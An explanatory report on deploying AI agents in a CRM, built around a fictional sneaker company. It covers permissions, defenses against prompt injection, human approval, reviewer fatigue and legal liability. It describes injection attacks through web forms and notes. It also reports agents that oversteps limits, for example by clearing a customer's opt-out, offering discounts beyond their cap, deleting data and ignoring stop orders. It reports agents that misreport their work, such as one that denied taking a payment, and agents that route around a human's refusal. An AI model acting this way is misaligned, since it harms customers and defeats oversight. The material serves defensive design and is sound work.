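Every request to a CRM runs under an account, and that account's permissions limit what a thief or a deceived agent can take. Cloud Kicks could run its lead agent under Delaney's account, a service account (one that belongs to software instead of a person) shared by several programs, or an account made for this agent alone.

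| Account | What a hostile enquiry can reach | What the access log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney's | Everything Delaney can see | Delaney's name, although she only asked for a summary |
| Shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | The shared account, whichever program made the request |
| The agent's own limited account | What the agent's job requires | This agent |

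Giving an agent Delaney's account can be risky even though the agent gets no more access than she has, because people rarely use all their access and an agent can. Delaney may have permission to open 40,000 leads but open only 60 a day, while an agent could read them all in a morning. Kayne McGladrey, a security specialist quoted by VentureBeat, says companies are cloning employees' accounts for their agents, which then use far more of the permissions than a person would.

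A separate account also makes an agent easier to stop, because Cloud Kicks can disable that account without locking Delaney out or breaking the other programs. Salesforce tells customers to give its sales agent "its own account and the right permissions". This is sound advice if someone works out which permissions the agent needs, but an administrator in a hurry may copy a sales manager's permissions instead, which could give the agent too much access.

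An agent that serves many employees may have access to records that some of them shouldn't see, so the software should allow a request only if both the agent and the person asking have permission.

For that to work, the software also has to verify who is making the request. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a flaw in the business software ServiceNow, found in October 2025, that let an attacker impersonate an employee by knowing only their email address. The attacker could then use AI agents with the employee's privileges. Correct permissions didn't prevent this because the software had misidentified the user. In ForcedLeak, by contrast, the employee was allowed to see the leads' email addresses, but the software then let those addresses be sent to someone else.

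### Defenses that work on a deceived agent

A filter is meant to detect an attack before it succeeds, by checking either the text the agent reads or the action it is about to take. Capsule's product checks each action, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Capsule Security launches AI shield to stop rogue acts*, reports an accuracy of 98 percent on a benchmark. But attackers can try repeatedly. If a filter catches 98 percent of hostile enquiries and an attacker submits 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 percent, assuming the filter's misses are independent. Filters are still useful because they stop careless attackers and can alert the company to persistent ones. However, they don't limit the harm from a message they miss, and an alert helps only if someone or something acts on it. When Capsule tested Copilot Studio, Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious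 but did not stop the data from leaving.

Developers can also separate untrusted text from instructions. A simple way is to label the form's text and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. This works only if the model follows that rule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on requests for confidential information in CRMArena-Pro suggest that models can be unreliable at following such rules.

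A stricter version uses two models, and only the one without tools reads the form:

```
the reader, which has no tools, gets the form and returns:
    product      one item from the price list
    quantity     a whole number from 1 to 10,000
    needed by    a date, or "none"

ordinary code rejects any other output

the agent, which has tools, gets only these three values
```

A hostile comment could make the reader return 5,000 pairs instead of 50, but a number can't contain an instruction to email the customer list. This restriction also keeps the agent from learning that Bosu's colleague spoke to Cloud Kicks last month. To get that information, an employee has to read the comment or the company has to add another field.

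Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires, works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The agent in the SalesBleed test had a general tool for querying records, so the hostile text could make it request anything the tool could reach. Cloud Kicks could instead give its lead agent one tool that opens the current lead and another that looks up products. Ordinary code would search for an existing account and show the result only to the salesperson. If the agent saw the result, a competitor could enter other companies' names in the form and learn from the replies which of them are customers.

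Limits on where an agent can send data still work after the model has been fooled, provided that ordinary code enforces them. They suit a service agent well, because it can be restricted to the address already on the customer's record. They help a lead agent much less, because it has to answer strangers at the address typed into the form, and an attacker can enter their own. Even a strict list of approved websites needs maintenance, as the expired domain in ForcedLeak showed.

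Limiting how many records an agent can open makes a theft smaller and slower. Suppose Cloud Kicks lets its agent open ten records per enquiry. One hostile form can then expose at most ten of the 40,000 leads, but an attacker who submits 4,000 forms could still get them all. A second limit of 2,000 records a day would stretch the theft to at least 20 days. The agent would also reach the daily limit on the first day and stop answering real customers, and someone in sales would probably report the problem.

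If Cloud Kicks has time for only one of these changes, it should remove the lead agent's access to other customers' records. The agent has to read text from strangers and reply to them, but it can do most of its job without those records.

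## How people supervise the agents

A lead agent that can't open other customers' records still writes to prospects and changes some records, and it will make some mistakes in both. Cloud Kicks can have an employee approve every action in advance, approve only certain kinds of action, watch the agent and step in when needed, or review its work afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three of these. A person who approves each decision is "in the loop", one who monitors the agent and handles exceptions is "on the loop", and one who sets goals and reviews overall results is "over the loop".

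Approving every action lets a person stop any mistake before it happens, but it is slow. If Aparna Bosu writes at 11 p.m., the agent can draft an answer in seconds, but she won't get it until Delaney arrives the next morning to approve it. Stepping in while the agent works requires someone to be watching and the mistake to unfold slowly enough to stop. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Reviewing the work afterwards takes little effort and lets a person correct a record, but not recall an email that has already been sent.

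### Which actions need approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that combines these methods. Software blocks every action on a forbidden list, allows every action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. How the gate treats an action depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do. In a CRM, it helps to consider financial damage separately from the effect on the customer, because a tactless email costs nothing to send but can still lose an account. The limits in this table are examples.

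| Action | Can Cloud Kicks undo it? | Value at stake | Effect on the customer | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a note | Yes, but another agent may already have used it | Little | None directly | Review a random sample afterwards |
| Changing a deal stage | Yes, but the forecast changes in the meantime | The deal's weight in the forecast | None, unless the change triggers an email | Let the agent act on deals up to $10,000, and approve larger ones |
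| Sending a first email | No | Little per email | Immediate | Approve each one at first, then monitor live and review a sample |
| Offering a discount | Only by disappointing the customer | The discount | Immediate | Let the agent offer up to 5 percent, approve up to 20, block the rest |
| Deleting a record | Only while a copy exists | Possibly the whole account | Lost orders or complaints | Approve every deletion, and delay it so that someone can cancel |

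A clumsy first email to one prospect is a small problem, but the same email to 5,000 is a large one, so the company should also require approval for any batch above a certain size. Salesforce's new default, which has a person confirm agents' emails, suits a new agent better than it suits mass outreach.

### A hundred hours a week

Suppose Cloud Kicks receives 3,000 leads a week, as Siemens does at its busiest, and an employee spends two minutes checking each one. That takes 100 hours a week, the full-time work of two and a half people. At $60 an hour, each check costs $2. Salesforce also charges $2 for its agent to work a lead, so checking every lead would double the cost per lead.

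A random sample costs much less. If 1 percent of the agent's actions are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a sample of n actions contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For n = 299, this is just over 95 percent. At one action per lead, the employee needs about ten hours.

But a sample can only show Cloud Kicks that the agent makes mistakes, not catch them all. If 30 of the 3,000 actions are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them on average, and the other 27 or so will stay in the CRM. A sample without errors is fairly good evidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the agent's actions are wrong, but it doesn't prove that none are. The employee also has to pick the actions at random, because someone who checks the first 299 on Monday will miss a faulty price list that the agent started using on Thursday.

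A sample of 299 actions can easily miss rare errors. Suppose that one action in 10,000 sends a customer's order history to a stranger. The sample would have a 3 percent chance of including such a case. For a 95 percent chance, someone would have to check about 30,000 actions, which would take 1,000 hours.

Severe errors therefore need targeted checks. Ordinary code can examine every action for a few warning signs, such as an email to an address that isn't on the customer's account, or the deletion of a record with an open order. If 40 of the week's 3,000 actions show one of these signs, an employee can review all 40 in 80 minutes. The random sample is still necessary, because targeted checks find only the kinds of error somebody anticipated.

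### What the reviewer needs to see

An employee can't sensibly answer the question "Update Bosu's opportunity?" To decide, she needs the proposed change, the previous value, the source of each fact and the consequences of saying yes:

```
Proposed change    discount on Aparna Bosu's order of 80 pairs: 14%
Previous value     0%
Source             Bosu's email of Tuesday, which asks for "the same
                   discount as last time" [open email]
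                   last order: no discount [open order]
If you approve     the price falls from $9,600 to $8,256, and the
                   software emails Bosu a new quote immediately
Can we undo it?    the record, yes; the email, no
```

Here the user can see the mistake from the sources, since Bosu had no discount last time. The last line follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests for permission. Many existing prompts omit such information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports about agents that work with people's files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not its effects.

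Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to have better information when judging an agent's request. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. A CRM agent could similarly ask to send a customer a price list into which it had earlier copied another customer's discounts.

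Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
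| The user's instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence probably helped too, but the evidence for this is weaker. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was a reduction of 7.9 points, and the 95 percent interval, from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, includes no effect. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

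The facts in this experiment came from a log kept by separate software. A CRM's approval screen should use such a log too, because the agent's own summary may falsely report success.

### Confident reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount signs that it is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied it in 36 people who each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they missed the error in 43 of 71 attempts at those two tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

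A reviewer who recognizes only 39 percent of errors has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one in the sample of 299 actions, instead of 95 percent.

A visible failure made people more careful, though apparently not for long. Participants found the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are few cases from few people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The problem is worse for reviewers of a good agent, who may see a hundred correct actions between two errors.

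Making the agent's work easier to read doesn't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a new display of an agent's steps, tested on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. The agent's reasonable-looking process had reassured many of them.

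The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labeling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A CRM that offers one button for "approve" and a six-field form for "reject" therefore makes bad approvals more likely.

The company can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. Cloud Kicks could put 20 prepared mistakes among a week's requests and count how many Delaney catches. Software would stop the mistakes from taking effect. The test would also remind her that the agent can be wrong.

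### Tired reviewers

Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

A more worrying result comes from a test by Anthropic in which, according to the website Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it sells the classifier and used the results to justify making automated review the default. Computer commands are also harder to judge than a 14 percent discount.

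Users of the same tool reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, so they apparently do read the plans. Cloud Kicks could therefore ask Delaney to approve the plan for an email campaign once, including the audience, the offer and the limits, then have ordinary code check that each email stays within that plan.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three kinds of approval in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a pass for an airport lounge. People who reviewed each action themselves blocked 60 percent of the excessive ones. With an automated reviewer that referred doubtful actions to a person, the figure was 54 percent. People who had written standing rules in advance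 blocked 40 percent.

The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision until the assistant was about to act. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the software showed them. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as excessive because nobody had requested it. Yan also recruited some participants only for the group with rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

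Requiring approval for every action worked best here and very badly at Anthropic, and the number of requests may be one reason. People can manage eighteen decisions in one sitting, but some who face hundreds turn the requests off, which contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A company should therefore save approvals for the few actions that need them, and give an employee a rule such as "never above 20 percent" only if she is willing to let the software enforce it.

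### When the agent asks and nobody answers

Escalation means passing a decision to a person. Escalating only when a model's confidence is low misses many errors, because models are often wrong even when their confidence is high. Yan tested this method with a model that sorted software tools by what they can do, so that rules could block the dangerous ones. Sending the model's low-confidence answers to a person reduced the share of dangerous tools that got past the rules only from 14 to 11 percent, and raised the share of harmless tools that caused an interruption from 4 to 7 percent.

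Agents sometimes ask for help without being told to. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cites Anthropic's finding that its programming agent stops to ask a question twice as often as people interrupt it. This doesn't show that it asks at the right moments, so ordinary code should send important cases to an employee, for example when two accounts match the customer's name, a discount exceeds the limit, the same tool has failed twice or the customer has asked for a person.

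When an agent hands a case to an employee, it should include the customer's request in the customer's own words, a list of what the agent has already done, and anything it has promised. It should also state exactly what the employee needs to decide. If it writes only "Customer unhappy, please advise", the employee has to read the whole conversation and may refund a payment that the agent has already refunded.

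Sometimes nobody responds, because the account executive is on vacation or the request arrived on a Friday evening. The software should have a plan for this:

```
hold the action, and tell Bosu when she can expect an answer

after 1 hour without a decision:     ask a second employee
after 4 hours without a decision:    alert the sales manager
after 24 hours without a decision:   cancel the request and
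                                     assign the case to a person

if someone approves before then:
    read the records again
    if anything relevant has changed, ask again
```

An agent should never treat a lack of reply as approval, but waiting for a reply can also do harm. If the agent suspects that a parcel has the wrong address and the courier leaves at 5 p.m., the parcel could go to the wrong town if nobody answers until Monday. For such cases, the company should choose a safe action in advance, such as keeping the parcel in the warehouse, and let the agent take that action without approval.

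The software also has to stop an agent from working around a person's refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit. If Delaney rejects a 14 percent discount, the software should also block the agent from giving Bosu ten free pairs, at least until an employee reopens the question.

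### Testing, trust and a way to stop

Before release, Cloud Kicks should test the agent on a copy of the CRM with invented customers, include cases it should escalate, and run each case several times. These tests will find many faults but not all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions for an agent that chooses its own steps.

The company should therefore extend the agent's authority gradually. The agent might start by only suggesting changes, as Vercel's did under its single reviewer. It could then make changes that an employee approves, and later make small changes without approval. Cloud Kicks might move the agent up a stage for one type of action after a random sample of 299 such actions contains no errors, and move it back a stage whenever someone changes the model, the instructions or the tools. An agent that is allowed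 to add notes should not automatically be allowed to offer discounts.

People often go by feel when giving an agent more authority. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let the company's programming agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they had partly replaced approval with intervention. This can work well if they still pay attention, but one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said "I become mindless" once the AI was doing a good job.

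Live monitoring software can count the agent's emails, discounts, rejected leads and repeated tool calls each hour, and alert an employee when a count is unusually high or low. If the agent normally sends 25 emails an hour, 200 may mean it is stuck in a loop, and none may mean it has stopped working. The software could pause the agent at 200 without waiting for anyone to read the alert.

Smaller signs of trouble are harder to judge. In an example from *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had shown where it was. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing when the step was there. After the first mistake, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's later claims more closely or let it carry on. For most CRM work, closer checking seems best. Taking over after every failed search would make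 the agent much less useful. Ignoring the failure is risky because an agent can make a wrong decision worse by basing further actions on it, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata says in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions were only text for the model to interpret. A reliable stop control disables the agent's account or removes its tools, so it works whatever the model does. It should also cancel unsent emails and any scheduled restart, and list half-finished processes so that employees can complete them or begin the restoration. Everyone who works with the agent should know where the control is, and the company should test it in advance.

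### The survey of British companies

In a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries, 53 percent of the British CIOs and 31 percent of all the CIOs had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). News sites reported the British figure in September 2026 as over half of UK firms having seen an agent go "rogue".

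Dataiku, which sponsored the survey, sells software for building and managing AI agents and benefits if companies think their agents are out of control. The News International gives neither the exact question nor the number of British respondents. Dataiku's previous survey included only 75 British CIOs among 600, according to MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. It covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If about an eighth of the new sample was British, or 86 people, the margin of error is around 11 points even if Harris chose them at random. British CIOs therefore probably did report more violations than average, but they may also have been more willing to admit them.

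The wording matters more than the margin. "Rogue" suggests an agent that has turned against its owner, whereas an agent that offers a 25 percent discount when the limit is 20 has also broken company policy and affected the business. Other surveys used different descriptions and got very different results:

| Sponsor and sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dataiku, 685 CIOs | An agent broke policy and affected the business or its customers | 31% (UK: 53%) |
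| Cequence Security, 202 technology and security leaders | Agents acted outside their intended scope | 65% |
| Cequence Security, the same leaders | This caused measurable harm | 29% |
| Rubrik, more than 800 respondents | A disruptive incident related to agents | 98% |

The Cequence figures come from *Two Thirds of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Khumalo, 2026), and the Rubrik figure comes from Economist Enterprise (2026), which ran that survey. Both sponsors sell security products. The two questions that mention harm or an effect on the business both gave results close to 30 percent, which is probably the better guide to how many large companies have had a problem worth reporting. None of the surveys shows how often an agent misbehaves, because a company with one bad discount in a million actions is counted the same as a company with a thousand bad discounts in a million.

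Of the British CIOs surveyed, 68 percent said they would need more than 24 hours to detect a malicious agent. At 3,000 leads a week, the agent at Cloud Kicks would handle about 430 leads in 24 hours. Only 49 percent of the CIOs could produce an audit trail showing what an agent had done. Without one, a company cannot review a sample of its agent's actions or work out which customers a mistake affected.

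## Who is accountable when an agent acts

Suppose Aparna Bosu asks Cloud Kicks in October to stop sending her marketing emails, and Susie Delaney ticks the opt-out box on Bosu's record. One day in November, Delaney tells an agent to get back in touch with customers who have gone quiet. At 10:14 that night, the agent finds an old web form on which Bosu asked for offers, treats it as her latest request and clears the opt-out. Two minutes later, it emails her a 30 percent discount on the 80 pairs of sneakers she was considering, which cuts the price from $9,600 to $6,720, even though Cloud Kicks limits the agent's discounts to 5 percent. The CRM's history lists Delaney as the person who changed the record, but she was asleep when it happened. The next morning, Bosu accepts the discount and asks why Cloud Kicks is still emailing her.

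### Six parties to one email

Cloud Kicks is the deployer, the company that uses the agent with its own customers and records. It paid a consultancy, the integrator, to set the agent up.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's training | That its models sometimes misjudge which document is current, but nothing about Bosu |
| CRM vendor | The platform, its default settings and what its logs record | That some customers give agents too much access |
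| Integrator | The agent's instructions and tools | That one tool could edit every field on a contact, and that the discount limit applied to quotes but not to emails |
| Cloud Kicks | Whether to use the agent, on which customers and with what checks | Its own discount limit and its duty to respect opt-outs |
| Administrator at Cloud Kicks | The agent's account and permissions | That the agent would act under Delaney's name, which was quicker to set up |
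| Delaney | The request | That Bosu had opted out, but not that the agent could change this |

Nobody listed in the table decided that Bosu should get the email, and each of them can truthfully point to someone else. Cloud Kicks can settle the argument more easily by asking separately who caused the email, who has to explain it and put it right, and who pays.

Several parties contributed to the mistake. Bosu would not have been contacted if the model had compared the dates, if the integrator had made the opt-out read-only, or if the administrator had given the agent its own limited account. Cloud Kicks is responsible for explaining the mistake and putting it right, because Bosu dealt with no one else and Cloud Kicks manages her record. It also pays first, though it may recover some of the money from the vendor or the integrator.

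### What the log has to show

The CRM's history contains one line about the change:

```
Nov 17, 22:14    Email opt-out: yes -> no    Changed by: Susie Delaney
```

On this evidence, Delaney ignored a customer's wishes late at night. A useful entry would separate the agent from the person it was working for:

```
Time            November 17, 22:14:07
Agent           follow-up agent, version 14, and the exact model version
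Account         the agent's own
Acting for      Susie Delaney, who wrote at 16:32: "Get back in touch
                with customers who have gone quiet"
Instructions    version 9
Data read       Bosu's contact record, version 12 (opt-out: yes)
                web form of March 4 ("send me offers": yes)
Tool call       update contact, field "email opt-out"
Old value       yes
New value       no
Approval        none requested
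```

The email also needs an entry, with the text the agent sent and the discount it offered. With both entries, Cloud Kicks can distinguish between several explanations that would look the same in the one-line history.

| What the log shows | What probably went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A session on Delaney's laptop and no activity by the agent | She changed the field by mistake | Delaney |
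| The agent read the opt-out and cleared it | The model misjudged which wish was newer and had a tool it didn't need | The integrator, and perhaps the model maker |
| The agent received a copy of the record from September | The software fetched old data | Whoever wrote that software |
| The web form contained an order to clear opt-outs | Prompt injection | The integrator, by keeping the tool away from an agent that reads forms |
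| An employee approved the change | The reviewer overlooked it, or the screen didn't show it | The reviewer or whoever designed the screen |

A log with all these fields can still be inadequate. If the agent can edit it, it is weak evidence of what happened. Different companies may also hold parts of it, for example if the integrator keeps the old instructions and the CRM vendor keeps the tool calls. Cloud Kicks can't store everything forever, because the log is full of customers' personal data. But if it deletes entries after 30 days and Bosu complains after 60, Cloud Kicks will have only the line that names Delaney as responsible.

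Making agents more accurate may also make their work harder to trace. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, points out in its analysis of agents, *Data protection and privacy risks*, that a company might improve accuracy by dividing work among several specialized agents. The company would then find it harder to tell what data the system used and where it made each decision.

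### Asking the agent why

The agent's explanation would be weak evidence if Cloud Kicks asked it why it cleared the opt-out. The answer would be fluent and probably include an apology, but the model would write it afterwards from the text it has been given, including the accusation in the question. It has no dependable way to look up the calculations that produced the tool call. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote a confession when asked, and an agent in CRM-Agent-Bench denied taking a payment that it had taken.

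Rerunning the task works better. Cloud Kicks can run a test copy of the agent on the same inputs 100 times with the old web form and 100 times without it. If the agent clears the opt-out in 40 runs with the form and in none without it, the form was almost certainly part of the cause. Cloud Kicks can do this only if the log contains the exact inputs and the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

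Bosu can hold Cloud Kicks to what its email said without waiting for the result or knowing which part of the software failed, as courts have started to confirm.

### What a chatbot tells a customer

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

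Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay CA$812.02, including CA$650.88 in damages.

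This was a small-claims decision, which doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It provided no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it didn't submit. A better-prepared company might have done better, particularly if it could show how it had tested the chatbot. The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position of someone who had never received the false information, but in practice they equaled the promised discount. By the same method, Bosu would get $2,880.

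A German court went further in May 2026, in a judgment published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had falsely told users that the two doctors who run it were certified specialists. The company tried nearly every defense that Cloud Kicks might think of:

- The chatbot worked autonomously, so no person had decided on its answers.
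- Nobody could determine whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the error.
- An outside firm had built the chatbot, using only the company's own correct texts.
- Users know that chatbots make mistakes.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected them all. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool and its answers as the company's own conduct. After the complaint, the company had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, and the court took this as proof that the company had been in control all along. This reasoning is somewhat harsh on companies that fix problems promptly, but it would apply to Cloud Kicks, which can make the opt-out read-only in an afternoon.

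The Hamm court left open whether a company is liable for a false statement prompted by a user's leading question. It also allowed an appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the court held the doctors liable, but the defendant was their company. As of June, the law firm knew of no similar American decision, but it thinks courts may in effect be moving towards strict liability, under which a company is liable even if it was careful.

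Companies that make their own AI can also be held liable for its output. Later in May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews, because the overviews were the operator's own content.

A Chinese case seems to point the other way. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a man who was looking up universities when a chatbot gave him the wrong location for a campus, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. He sued its developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI cannot express a legally binding intention, and that the developer had met its obligations by warning users about errors. But this was a general chatbot making an absurd promise unrelated to any sale. Cloud Kicks sells sneakers,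 and 30 percent off a large order sounds like something its sales department might offer.

### The $6,720 order

American law has had rules for contracts made by software since long before language models. A definition from 2000 in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title covers programs that act independently, "without review or action by an individual" at the time, which describes the agent at 10:16 p.m. well. Under the same title's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, a contract doesn't lose its force just because such a program helped make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

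State laws are similar. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction*, lets software form a contract with a person, or with other software when nobody has looked at the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the uniform act it is based on, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Under these rules, a company cannot reject an offer just because a machine made it, but the rules leave open when a machine's offer binds the company. American courts would probably look to apparent authority, a doctrine developed for human agents. Under this doctrine, a company is bound if it gave the customer good reason to believe that its representative could make the deal, even if the representative broke an internal rule.

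The law article *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer who got a chatbot to raise a discount to 80 percent and generate a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and canceled the order. That customer had reason to suspect something was wrong. By contrast, Bosu did not coax the agent, got a specific price from the company's own address, and had no way to know about the 5 percent limit. Cloud Kicks could have withdrawn the offer before she accepted, but nobody was awake to do it. The company should probably sell her the sneakers for $6,720.

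Consumer regulators take much the same view of promises. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. These consumer rules would protect someone buying one pair for personal use, but may not protect Bosu, who is buying for her office.

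### The email she had refused

European law is strictest about the opt-out. If Bosu worked in Dublin, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, would give her an absolute right to object to direct marketing. The right covers a work address that identifies her. Once she objected, Cloud Kicks would have to stop using her data for marketing.

In 2024 the European Court of Justice decided a very similar case that involved no AI. The legal database company juris kept sending advertising to a German lawyer after he had objected, and blamed an employee who hadn't followed instructions. The court ruled that a company can't escape liability just by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority. The same reasoning probably applies when software makes the mistake. But the court also required the lawyer to show actual damage, and one unwanted email with a generous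 discount may not have caused Bosu any.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. The ICO notes that British law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A record that shows Bosu accepting marketing fits this definition. So does the history entry with Delaney's name, because it is personal data about her. She can and should ask Cloud Kicks to correct it.

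Bosu would get less help from the rules on automated decisions, which cover decisions made with little human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. People have a right to know about such decisions, contest them and ask for a person to step in. An unwanted discount almost certainly wouldn't qualify, but refusing someone credit could.

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act gives companies ten business days to act on an opt-out from marketing emails. Cloud Kicks processed Bosu's opt-out in time but later reversed it. Bosu can't sue under this law herself, because Congress left enforcement to government agencies, the states and internet providers.

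A phone call would have been riskier for Cloud Kicks. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a company needs a person's prior consent to make a marketing call to their mobile phone using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The person called can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, trial courts no longer have to follow the commission's interpretation, but the word "artificial" seems to cover synthetic voices anyway.

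### Two European laws with new dates

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required the provider of a system designed to deal directly with people to make sure they know it is AI, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that this year's amendments postponed only a few of the transparency duties. One was the duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content. For systems already on the market, the transition period ended on December 2 (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg.

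The provider is normally the company that develops the system, but Cloud Kicks may count as one if it commissions an agent and runs it under its own name. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that when the European Commission published guidelines in July, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen mentioned AI agents alongside chatbots. So if the agent answers Bosu's replies, she should be told that it is software. But telling her wouldn't excuse the email, because she had asked Cloud Kicks not to send her any.

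The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. It applies only to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, but not purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it. Bosu's lost discount and Cloud Kicks' lost margin therefore wouldn't qualify, even if the agents were first sold after that date.

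### Delaney's name

Bosu has little reason to sue Delaney, but Delaney could still lose her job over the change. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The history entry puts Delaney in that position by default.

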